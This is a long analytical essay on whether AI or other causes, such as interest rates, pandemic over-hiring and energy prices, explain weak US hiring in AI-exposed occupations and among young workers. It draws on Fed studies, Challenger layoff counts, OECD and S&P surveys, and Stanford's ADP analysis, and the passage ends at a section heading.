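Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, make the strongest case that something other than AI hurt the exposed occupations in particular. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and benefits if people don't blame AI for lost jobs. Their argument still deserves an answer because it draws on more than 238 million US job postings and others can check its claims.

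The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, at the fastest pace in four decades. Higher rates make new projects more expensive to finance, so companies hire fewer people. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and then fell sharply. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. The two economists consider these sectors the most sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. Vacancies in exposed occupations had also dropped more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

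They also doubt that companies could have replaced workers so quickly. Almost half of the job losses that the Stanford economists first found among young software engineers and customer service workers happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to outside developers only that March, and it didn't release a version for businesses until August. This timing is persuasive evidence against replacement, but less persuasive evidence against an effect on hiring, because a manager who expects AI to do a job soon can leave the vacancy unfilled before the tool works.

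The interest-rate explanation depends on AI-exposed industries reacting unusually strongly to changes in rates. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, tested this with government records that link workers to their employers. It found that employment, hiring and departures in highly exposed industries are not particularly sensitive to unexpected rate changes. Such changes up to 2023 could explain at most a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025, and the paper found no evidence that they could explain the rapid fall in hiring.

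Newer data from the Stanford researchers also weaken the interest-rate argument. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that the gap for young workers kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remained after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. The researchers still call their findings descriptive rather than causal. Higher rates probably explain a small part of the weak hiring in the exposed occupations.

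Economists may soon have to separate the effects of interest rates and AI on hiring again. The Fed's benchmark rate was 3.75% to 4% in October 2026, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), and two economists at the consultancy EY-Parthenon expected increases in both December and January. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects payroll growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027 because of both higher rates and AI.

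### Pandemic over-hiring and energy prices

US employers added an average of 491,000 jobs a month in 2021 and 2022, and the correction that followed fits the timing of the decline in industries exposed to AI. Goldman's economists already accept that over-hiring explains part of the decline in tech.

Moder and Pommer's *AI and the US labour market* compares US employment in 2025 with 2019, before the hiring boom began. Occupations at high risk of substitution by AI had lost more than 4% of their jobs, while those at low risk had grown by 13%. A boom followed by an equal correction would have left employment the same in both years, so over-hiring can't explain all of the weakness. However, three of those six years came before ChatGPT, and some of the decline in clerical work would have happened without it.

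Energy prices matter only for 2026, because petrol became more expensive after the war on Iran began. Drivers who pay more for fuel have less to spend in restaurants and hotels, and delivery companies face higher costs. If energy prices were holding back hiring, the effect would probably appear in those industries rather than in offices.

### The jobs report of 4 December 2026

The November payroll figures fit the energy explanation, but monthly figures are too noisy for this to mean much. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 12,600, while professional and business services gained 17,000 and information, one of the industries that use AI most, gained 1,000. Couriers and messengers lost 22,000 jobs after gaining 18,000 in October, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*, and the official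 report described leisure and hospitality employment as little changed.

The national total is just as uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* gives the margin of error for a monthly payroll change as about 122,000 in either direction, at 90% confidence. November's reported loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore compatible with a range from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. The report is evidence against a loss of several hundred thousand jobs, but it can't show whether employment rose or fell, let alone detect a drag of 16,000 jobs. Revisions can also be larger than 16,000 jobs. The Bureau cut its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 after more employers replied and it recalculated the seasonal adjustment.

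Waiting for more data doesn't fully solve this. If the errors in different months were independent, averaging over a year would reduce the margin to about 35,000 jobs a month, still twice Goldman's April estimate. The Bureau also corrects its payroll count once a year using unemployment insurance records. Over the past decade these corrections have averaged 0.2%, up or down. That is about 320,000 jobs today, more than the 192,000 that AI would subtract in a year on Goldman's April estimate.

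Longer trends within an industry are more informative. Employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, or about 7,000 a month. AI could be the cause, since finance was on the list in the memo that circulated in October. But finance is also one of the industries that Iscenko and Curto Millet consider most sensitive to interest rates, and lending businesses lost 6,000 jobs in November. The payroll figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

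### How AI can get the blame for interest rates

When two possible causes occur together, it can be impossible to tell from the data which one is responsible. Economists call this an identification problem. Suppose the software and home care industries each have a million workers, and 60% of software firms use AI, compared with 10% of home care firms. Both industries normally grow by 2% a year, and AI has no effect on jobs in either.

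Then interest rates rise. Software firms, which depend on investors' money, stop hiring, and their employment shrinks by 1%. Home care is barely affected, and its employment grows by 1.5%. An economist who looks only at AI use sees that it is 50 percentage points higher in software and that employment there grew 2.5 points more slowly, and concludes that every 10 points of AI use lowered growth by half a point. That would mean AI destroyed 30,000 software jobs in a year, when in this example it destroyed none.

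The mistaken estimate fits these data perfectly. It implies that both industries would have grown by 2% without AI, which is their actual normal rate. Data from more industries of the same two kinds would only make the economist more confident in the estimate. An industry where many firms use AI but few depend on borrowed money would help separate the two causes. If it kept growing at 1.5%, interest rates would be the more likely cause, and if it shrank by 1%, AI would be.

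The sceptics' argument has the same problem. The two industries would look the same as they do now if AI had caused the whole difference and interest rates none of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet show that workers exposed to AI are concentrated in rate-sensitive sectors. This means the two possible causes overlap, but it doesn't establish that interest rates caused the difference.

### Tests that could separate the causes

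If generative AI is weakening hiring, the effect should not appear before the technology does. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa of the New York Fed compared vacancies in occupations with high and low AI exposure from 2018 to 2025. Vacancies in the more exposed occupations fell behind, but the gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear break after ChatGPT's release, and stopped growing after 2023. They concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not the main driver.

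This is a serious problem for the claim that AI explains the whole gap. It also weakens the interest-rate explanation, because the Fed did not start raising rates until 2022. Some older change must have been affecting these occupations, perhaps one related to the pandemic.

The gap in vacancies stopped growing, but this is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. Vacancies lead to new hires, while headcount depends on hiring over many years. An occupation whose vacancies stay 10% lower than others' will keep falling further behind in employment, at least until fewer people leave it. A steady gap in vacancies is therefore consistent with the widening gap in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The evidence on timing is also mixed. The Census Bureau paper reports some earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, but also an abrupt fall in early-career job gains when ChatGPT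 was released.

Comparing occupations within the same industry removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole industry equally. Moder and Pommer did this with narrowly defined US industries and still found a growing gap between occupations at high and low risk of substitution. This is the best evidence against blaming all of the weak hiring on interest rates or tariffs. It doesn't rule out causes that affect some occupations in an industry more than others, such as moving office work abroad.

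Data on individual firms could help more, because they show whether companies that adopt AI hire less than similar companies that don't. So far, adopters mostly haven't hired less. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that Danish workplaces adopting AI created and cut jobs at the same rate as before. Revelio Labs (2026), which sells workforce data, reported that headcount had risen by 27% at US firms that had adopted AI successfully. But it also found that demand for new workers in the most vulnerable occupations had fallen by 36% since November 2022, relative to the least exposed ones.

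Successful firms are more likely to have money for AI and to be growing anyway, so the 27% is weak evidence of AI's effect. Comparisons between firms also miss jobs lost at competitors. If an advertising agency uses AI to win clients from its rivals, it may hire while the rivals shrink, and the comparison would make AI appear to increase employment.

Other regional Fed banks have tried to measure how much of the weakness goes with AI:

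- At the Dallas Fed, Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, which suggested a slight effect on overall unemployment. The Dallas Fed later reported that employment in the most exposed tenth of sectors had fallen by 1% since late 2022.
- St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* compares several possible causes in a single analysis, including weaker demand for labour in general. According to CIO Dive, its economists attributed roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. In this account employers want skills that young applicants lack, which is different from AI doing their work.

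These results are consistent with Goldman's modest national estimate, and they suggest that other causes explain most of the weakness, even among young people. But the Fed's reports from businesses had become more worrying by the autumn. In October, five of its 12 districts described AI as starting to cause job losses, according to *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026), which noted that the official jobs data did not show this yet.

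### Goldman's finding on mismatch

In a result Goldman published in May 2026, Elsie Peng and Ronnie Walker found that the mismatch between workers and jobs was lower than when ChatGPT launched, and slightly lower than before the pandemic, Fortune reported. This seems at first to help the sceptics. Goldman's index measures the share of jobseekers who would have to change occupation for every occupation to have the same number of openings per jobseeker. Suppose 50 nurses and 50 clerks are looking for work, and there are 70 openings for nurses and 30 for clerks. Twenty of the 100 jobseekers would have to switch, so the mismatch is 20%.

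Peng and Walker credit AI with part of the improvement. Many of the occupations it can most easily take over, such as secretaries and sales representatives, had severe labour shortages in 2022. As openings in those occupations fell, their number moved closer to the number of people looking for that work. The economists called this timing fortuitous and warned that the next stage of AI deployment will probably require workers to adapt more.

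The mismatch index can fall even when jobs are no easier to find. It would stay the same if half the openings in every occupation disappeared. The finding is also consistent with the sceptics' explanation, because higher interest rates and the end of over-hiring would have reduced openings in occupations where there had been too many.

Goldman's data suggest that the fall in openings was more than a return to normal. Occupations with higher exposure to substitution had fewer openings than in 2019, before the shortages began. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, a typical difference between occupations, was associated with 12% fewer openings relative to the 2019 average. The data don't show when the decline started.

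The New York Fed published its analysis on the same day and reached a different conclusion. Goldman compared job openings with 2019, while the New York Fed traced when the gap appeared. Both can be right if exposed occupations are well below their 2019 level but began falling behind before ChatGPT. Fortune explained the different conclusions by saying that only Goldman distinguishes AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them. That is at most a smaller part of the explanation, because the New York Fed's exposure score also gives more weight to tasks that people use AI to automate.

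### How far Goldman's reply answers the sceptics

Goldman's best reply to all these objections is that the same pattern appears across rich countries and is strongest where working AI tools already exist. The international evidence helps rule out purely American causes, such as lower immigration to the US, but it does much less to rule out higher interest rates, because central banks in most rich countries began raising them at around the same time. The slowdown in job openings that Goldman dates to the second half of 2022 fits higher rates as well as it fits AI.

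A better test would compare countries. If interest rates were responsible, hiring for exposed jobs should have weakened most where rates rose most, regardless of how many firms use AI. Japan would be especially useful because its central bank kept its main rate below zero until March 2024. Domestic interest rates could not easily explain weak hiring in exposed Japanese industries before then. Press accounts of Goldman's August study include no such comparison.

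The argument about working tools is more convincing. A general slowdown caused by interest rates should hit home-building and property sales harder than call centres, and it doesn't obviously explain why call centres, graphic design and advertising are among the weakest industries. AI is an obvious explanation because it can already do much of that work. For call centres, the main alternative explanation is offshoring. To rule it out, Goldman would have to check call-centre employment in the countries that receive the work, such as India and the Philippines. If it had grown there by about as much as it fell in the rich countries, offshoring would be the better explanation.

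## What layoff announcements and employer surveys show

Statistics on industries and occupations can't show why a particular company cut jobs, but companies often give a reason. The most widely quoted count of these reasons is by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. It attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

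### How Challenger counts

Each month Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced, whether or not anyone has left yet, and sorts them by industry and stated reason. It has recorded AI as a separate reason since 2023. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns that the report doesn't separate cuts due soon from those due much later, or layoffs from cuts made by not replacing people who leave.

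Challenger seems to file each job cut under a single reason. In November 2026, the five most common reasons, led by market and economic conditions (25,107) and AI (20,992), added up to about 70,000 of the month's 75,321 cuts, according to Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026). When a company has several reasons, somebody has to choose one, which can take some interpretation. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" large cuts to AI, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

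Public announcements also cover only a small part of all layoffs. New claims for unemployment benefits came to 181,000 in the week of Thanksgiving, the lowest since 1969, though the holiday lowered the number a little. Even that rate would mean nearly 800,000 claims a month, about ten times the cuts employers announced in November.

### What the swings mean

The AI figures in the table are erratic. The figures for late 2025 come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) and ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why it’s so hard to find a job* (2025), and the March figure comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. The December figure is the difference between Challenger's running totals.

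| Month | Announced US job cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 |
| November 2025 | 6,280 |
| December 2025 | about 140 |
| March 2026 | 15,341 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 |
| September 2026 | 3,961 |
| October 2026 | 1,265 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 |

The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI depends mostly on when a few large employers announce their plans and how they explain them. The count fell by 97% between May and October and then jumped almost 17-fold in a month, while the Census Bureau's AI adoption rate rose gradually all year.

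In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its manufacturing and supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by the end of the decade, according to Newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, compared with 2,304 a year earlier, and insurers announced 5,711. Procter & Gamble and Allstate are in those two industries and could account for most of the month's AI total, though some of the jobs may not disappear for years.

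The November figures support Goldman's claim that the effect is reaching other industries. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for all reasons combined, according to the breakdown in *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), so at least 14,000 of the cuts attributed to AI must have come from other industries. Andy Challenger noted the same change, but he said companies were linking "AI and automation" to long-term plans, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026). In factories and warehouses, automation can mean robots and conveyor belts rather than generative AI. Goldman's correlation between AI use and weak employment excludes manufacturing, so Procter & Gamble's plan is poor evidence for it.

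Year-to-date totals are more informative. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI so far in 2026 are 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose even faster, from about 5% to 21%, but this comparison exaggerates the change because the 2025 total included almost 294,000 cuts linked to the federal government's cost-cutting drive. Challenger's figures can't show whether AI is displacing more people or more companies are willing to name it as a reason.

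### Goldman's count and the jobs that both counts miss

Goldman keeps a similar count. In the December tracker, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs put layoffs attributed to AI at 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg explained that they counted only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI. Challenger's total from 2023 to October 2026 was 193,226, and the two counts are almost identical for October. They probably include many of the same announcements, so adding them together would probably count many layoffs twice. Infobae (2026) noted that nobody has published how much they overlap.

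Neither number is an estimate of how many more jobs there would be without AI. Challenger's count of AI job cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026. That is close to Goldman's estimates of the monthly net drag, but mostly by coincidence, because the drag also reflects jobs that employers never created.

The jobs that were never created are the bigger problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims clerks and a tenth of them leave each year. If it stops replacing them, it will have 810 after two years without laying anyone off. A law firm that used to hire 50 graduates a year can hire 30 instead. Neither has layoffs to announce, so neither appears in Goldman's count. Challenger would include the insurer only if the company announced a plan to shrink.

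Economists at Denmark's central bank found that Danish companies that adopted AI behave much like this insurer (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026, *AI Adoption and Firm Size*). The economists matched a survey of companies' AI use with monthly wage records and followed the companies that first used AI in 2023. These companies were larger than others and employed more people in exposed occupations, which would have made a direct comparison misleading, so the economists measured how far each company's employment had departed from its own earlier path.

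By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further behind that path than non-adopters had. The whole difference came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and it was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI. This contradicts the earlier Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found no effect but had less time to detect one. A weakness of the newer study is that if early adopters had been growing unusually fast before 2023, a later return to normal growth would look like an effect of AI.

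The gap also came entirely from companies with fewer than 100 full-time staff. A count of public announcements would miss them because companies that small rarely make the news when they shrink, and because these companies didn't lay people off. Their effect on total Danish employment was still too small to detect, and the economists attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries to AI adoption.

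### American Express

On 23 October, three days before Hatzius's note, American Express announced that it would cut 5% of its global workforce. This was around 3,800 jobs, according to NDTV's *American Express Cutting 5% Of Global Workforce*, an AFP story. If AI-related job cuts were spreading beyond tech, they would have to appear at employers like this one, a payments company with rising profits.

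American Express's chief executive, Stephen Squeri, told analysts that the aim was a "more agile and efficient organization" with more capacity to invest in the company's priorities. He also said that the company already uses AI to automate processes, but did not say that it had taken over the work of the people losing their jobs. On an earlier results call, he had predicted a "tremendous creation of new jobs" from AI, according to Digital Transactions' *Why AmEx Is Going Full Steam Ahead in AI*.

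Christophe Le Caillec, the finance chief, put more emphasis on AI. He told CNBC that the restructuring was meant to make the company "leaner, more agile, and also to prepare for AI", according to an article that Formosa Deportiva reproduced as *American Express is cutting 5% of its workforce to prepare for AI*. The company wanted to remove layers of management and give each remaining manager more people to supervise, so that it could automate its processes over the coming quarters and years. By this account, the company is cutting jobs before it automates because executives think a simpler organisation will be easier to automate.

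American Express also had an ordinary reason to cut jobs, because its expenses had risen by about 9% in the third quarter. Bloomberg's report, which The Straits Times ran as *Amex to slash 5% of headcount as CEO seeks to reduce expenses* (2026), treated the cuts mainly as a response to rising costs, while CNBC said in its headline that they were to prepare for AI. American Express gave AFP no further details, so it isn't clear which jobs will go or how many of them AI could do.

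Challenger can't have attributed the whole cut to AI, because its October AI total for all employers was only 1,265. It may have counted only the American part of the cut, or filed it under another reason. Attributing all 3,800 jobs to AI would have made October's total four times as high, so the monthly figure can depend heavily on how Challenger classifies one ambiguous announcement.

### When the stated reason is misleading

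American Express was fairly open about its mixed motives, but other companies may have reasons to exaggerate AI's part. A chief executive who says AI has made the company more efficient sounds better prepared for the future than one who admits to hiring too many people. Citing AI doesn't always impress investors, though. NDTV Profit's *American Express Shares Tank Nearly 4% After Slashing 5% Of Global Workforce* reported that the company's shares fell by nearly 4% after its announcement, despite strong results.

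Even an honest company can also find it hard to separate its reasons for cutting jobs. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a study by Goldman economist Ronnie Walker of what large US companies said about their third-quarter 2025 results. Companies that had discussed AI in relation to their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others, but so had those that talked most about tariffs. Some planned to offset higher costs by hiring less or investing in AI. If a tariff pushes a company to buy AI software that replaces ten people, both the tariff and AI are causes, but a count that records one reason per cut will omit one of them.

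Companies also make many of the cuts they link to AI before the technology has done any work. In a survey of nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe, the employment law firm Littler found that 28% reported cuts linked to "actual or anticipated" AI use, up from 13% in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Cuts made in anticipation can be mistakes. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics found that some companies had reversed AI-related cuts after their service quality suffered, according to Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report*.

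The opposite error, in which a company doesn't mention AI as a reason for job cuts, is harder to detect. Naming AI can frighten the remaining staff and annoy customers, so a company can call the cut a restructuring instead. Restructuring was the stated reason for another 8,092 job cuts in Challenger's November figures.

Workers' reports suggest that the counts might miss many job losses. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Applied to the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls, that share would be 4.8 million people, or 23 times Goldman's 208,000. This is hard to believe because the measured effects on employment are so small. The 3% amounts to fewer than 40 respondents, so a few careless answers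 would change the result, and laid-off workers may not know their employer's real motive.

Companies' layoff announcements probably exaggerate AI's role in those layoffs more than they understate it, since so many companies cite AI that they have yet to put to use. But the announcements may not overstate AI's total effect on jobs, because they leave out nearly all the hiring that companies decided against because of AI.

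### How AI spending can cost jobs without doing the work

AI can also be the real reason for a cut without replacing anyone. Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is." Suppose a company has $100 million a year for staff and technology, and its managers decide to spend $10 million more on AI. If the budget stays the same, they have to cut $10 million elsewhere, and the easiest place may be a team whose work AI can't do. The remaining employees then do more, or the company does less. Oxford Economics thinks disruption in the affected sectors often reflects budget shifts like this rather than AI directly replacing workers.

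A company that has replaced people with working software has little reason to hire them back, but one that cut a team to pay for AI may need to rehire if the investment disappoints, and could do so once it spends less on AI. Cuts made to pay for AI can also fall on jobs with little AI exposure. Goldman's comparisons between occupations would miss those cuts, or even understate AI's effect, because the less exposed occupations would look worse too.

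### The OECD survey

A representative survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches companies that have made no announcement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published one on 1 December 2026. The OECD says it covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries, including the US, Britain and Germany. In Belgium and Poland, it surveyed only workers.

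Among employers that use AI, 11% had reduced their workforce over the past year and 39% had increased it. Among those that don't use AI, 12% had made cuts. Of the employers that use AI and cut staff, 9% said AI had played a major part and 24% said it had played a minor one. OECD's *The employment impact of AI* concludes that the results do not point to widespread displacement today.

Of the employers that said AI played any role in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had been hit harder than experienced staff, and 9% said the reverse. Similarly, 45% reported a greater effect on low-skilled workers and 18% on highly skilled workers, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*.

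The finding on inexperienced staff rests on few employers. Out of every 1,000 employers that use AI, 110 made cuts. About ten of those called AI a major factor and 26 called it a minor one. Of these 36, about 17 (47%) said inexperienced staff had fared worse and about three (9%) said experienced staff had. Even if every employer in the survey used AI, fewer than about 300 would have answered this question. The gap is wide enough that its direction is probably right, but few of the employers that use AI made cuts they linked to it.

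The survey is also the best available indication of how much the layoff counts leave out. Among employers that reduced staff because of AI, 38% only paused hiring and so had no layoffs to announce, 28% only dismissed people, and 31% did both, according to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*.

Similar shares of AI users and non-users made cuts, 11% and 12%, but this is weaker evidence that AI is harmless. The survey asked whether employers had grown or shrunk, so it would not detect companies that were still growing but below trend, as many of the Danish adopters may have been. The shares also count employers rather than jobs, so a large company that cuts thousands of jobs can count no more than a small one that adds two.

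### Surveys that ask about AI's own effect

Surveys specifically about AI's effect on staffing are less reassuring. *AI impact on employment 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026), from the financial data company S&P Global, subtracts the share of businesses that cut staff because of AI from the share that added staff because of it. The result was minus 5 percentage points worldwide over the past 12 months, after a neutral to slightly positive result in the company's previous report. This is compatible with the OECD's 39%, since a business can hire for many reasons while AI reduces the number of people it needs. Only 24% of the businesses gave lower headcount as an aim of their AI projects, compared with 64% for more efficient processes.

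Employers have so far tended to expect more job cuts from AI than they make. About a year ago, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within 12 months. In this year's survey, 14% said it had, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Among employers surveyed by the OECD that use AI, only 9% expect it to reduce their total headcount in the year ahead, while 71% expect no effect and 19% expect an increase.

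## Whether AI is what is hurting younger workers

If companies respond to AI mainly by hiring less, most of the people who lose out will be young, because almost everyone starting a career is looking for a job. Young Americans in AI-exposed occupations have fallen behind both their older colleagues and young people in other work, but it is harder to show that AI is the reason.

### Why AI might affect beginners first

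Much of what a new graduate brings to an office comes from textbooks and written procedures, the same kind of text that AI models are trained on. A senior colleague also knows things that nobody wrote down, such as which clients will accept a compromise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace "codified" knowledge, which comes from textbooks, but makes "tacit" knowledge, which comes from experience, more valuable. Beginners also tend to get routine tasks whose results are easy to check, so giving those tasks to a machine is less risky.

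The three economists ran a rough test of this idea by scoring occupations on both kinds of knowledge. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. But the entry-level result is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. They measured codified knowledge by the education an occupation requires, so the test can't distinguish the effect of AI from anything else that hurt graduates' employment.

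Beginners are also at a disadvantage because leaving a vacancy open involves much less expense and disruption than dismissing staff. Dismissals can mean severance pay, legal risk and the loss of people who know how the company works.

Employment figures so far mostly show younger workers faring worse than senior ones, but AI could also work in their favor. Young workers are cheaper, and Lichtenberg pointed out that they are also the generation most fluent in AI tools. A company could decide that a junior employee with good software can replace an expensive senior one.

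### Goldman's results for entry-level workers

In the April note, Elsie Peng counted people under 30 as entry-level workers and people aged 31 to 50 as experienced, so a 29-year-old with ten years in the job still counted as entry-level. Peng found that in the occupations most exposed to AI substitution, the unemployment gap between these groups was wider than its pre-pandemic average.

IBTimes UK put the increase at 0.6 percentage points, a figure that probably comes from Peng's note. For example, if unemployment had been three points higher among the young before the pandemic, it would now be 3.6 points higher, or six more unemployed people per 1,000 young workers.

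IBTimes UK also reported that the wage gap had grown by 1.3%, which could mean 1.3 percentage points or 1.3% of the earlier gap. If experienced workers used to earn 40% more than beginners, the first reading would mean they now earn 41.3% more. The second would mean they earn about 40.5% more, a negligible increase.

Peng's regression gives a larger figure. According to Lichtenberg, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to substitution was associated with a wage gap about 3.3 percentage points wider. The two figures don't have to match, because the regression compares occupations, while the 1.3% is a change over time.

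Goldman's August study of more than 800 occupations measured headcount instead. Financial Express described its entry-level workers as people at the beginning of their careers but gave no age limit. For this group, a 10% exposure to AI was associated with annual headcount growth that was more than 0.2 percentage points lower in the US and more than 0.6 points lower in Australia. For workers of all ages, growth was about 0.1 points lower in the US, France and Canada. At the US entry-level rate, an occupation where AI could do half the work would add entry-level workers at least one point a year more slowly than an occupation with no exposure.

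IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that the drag on entry-level workers is more than three times the drag on the whole workforce. That ratio seems to describe developed economies in general, since the rounded US figures suggest one closer to two. The US effect is at the bottom of the range Goldman reported, even though the bank considers the US evidence on AI and jobs the most compelling.

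Goldman's figures for young technology workers have been less steady. In August 2025, Joseph Briggs said that unemployment had risen faster among these workers than across the tech sector or among young workers in general (Rogelberg, 2025, *Goldman Sachs economist warns Gen Z tech workers are first on the chopping block*). By the end of May 2026, their unemployment was back in line with the rest of the tech workforce, according to Lichtenberg. In December, Goldman reported that it was above the tech average again, according to Wilkins. Young tech workers are a small group, so some of this movement is probably noise.

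### How Stanford measured a 19% gap

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab used them to follow the same set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure and compared employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with that in the other three.

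Suppose that in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, exposed jobs and less exposed jobs each employed 1,000 young people. By June 2026 the exposed jobs employ 900 and the less exposed jobs 1,200. If the exposed jobs had grown as fast, they would also employ 1,200. They employ 300 fewer than that, a gap of 25%, although the number of young people in them fell by only 10%.

In the real data, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than losses in the exposed ones.

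The measure also counts some people twice. If 50 people who would have become junior programmers train as electricians instead, the exposed group loses 50 workers and the other group gains 50. Starting from 1,000 in each, that alone would produce a gap of almost 10%, with nobody out of work. This is why the gap can be 19% even though overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms was only about 2% lower than in November 2022. That is still a poor result, because employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%.

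Press reports that the gap grew from 13% to 19% would exaggerate the change. The 13% figure, from the study's first version in August 2025, came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen now prefer, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. They acknowledge in the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026) that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices.

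### What points to AI

Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%, so these aren't simply occupations in decline. The young are also not losing their jobs more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the share of workers leaving had fallen since 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and that among the young it had fallen at least as much in the most exposed ones. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. (The economists cite a possible exception, a California study by Hyman and colleagues with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates.)

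The most direct evidence that AI is hurting younger workers comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its AI model, Claude, hand over a task entirely (automation) or work through it with the model (collaboration). Among 22- to 25-year-olds, one standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower between November 2022 and June 2026. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Collaboration had no significant relationship with employment among young workers and a small positive one among those over 40. There is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates or a fall in tech hiring would produce this pattern.

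Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This is weaker evidence, since those states may also have more of the companies that cut back for other reasons. But the national result isn't confined to the tech industry, since leaving out computer occupations hardly changed it and leaving out technology firms made the gap only slightly smaller.

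Studies with other data give some support to the view that AI is hurting younger workers. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job postings and found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. In Sweden, researchers at Örebro University and the research institute Ratio found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was down by as much as 5.5% in early 2025, while employment of people over 50 at the same employers rose slightly, as Realtid reported in *Goldman: AI pressar ingångsjobben i Europa*. The Swedish researchers still attributed the overall fall in the country's job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

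The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, reported that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those losses were in industries highly exposed to AI. Those industries employed 173,000 more people in their fifties, according to IBTimes UK. South Korea is ageing quickly, which would reduce the number of young workers and increase the number of older ones even without AI. The totals therefore exaggerate AI's possible effect, though ageing alone doesn't explain why almost all the losses were in the exposed industries.

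### Why a hiring slowdown could look like AI

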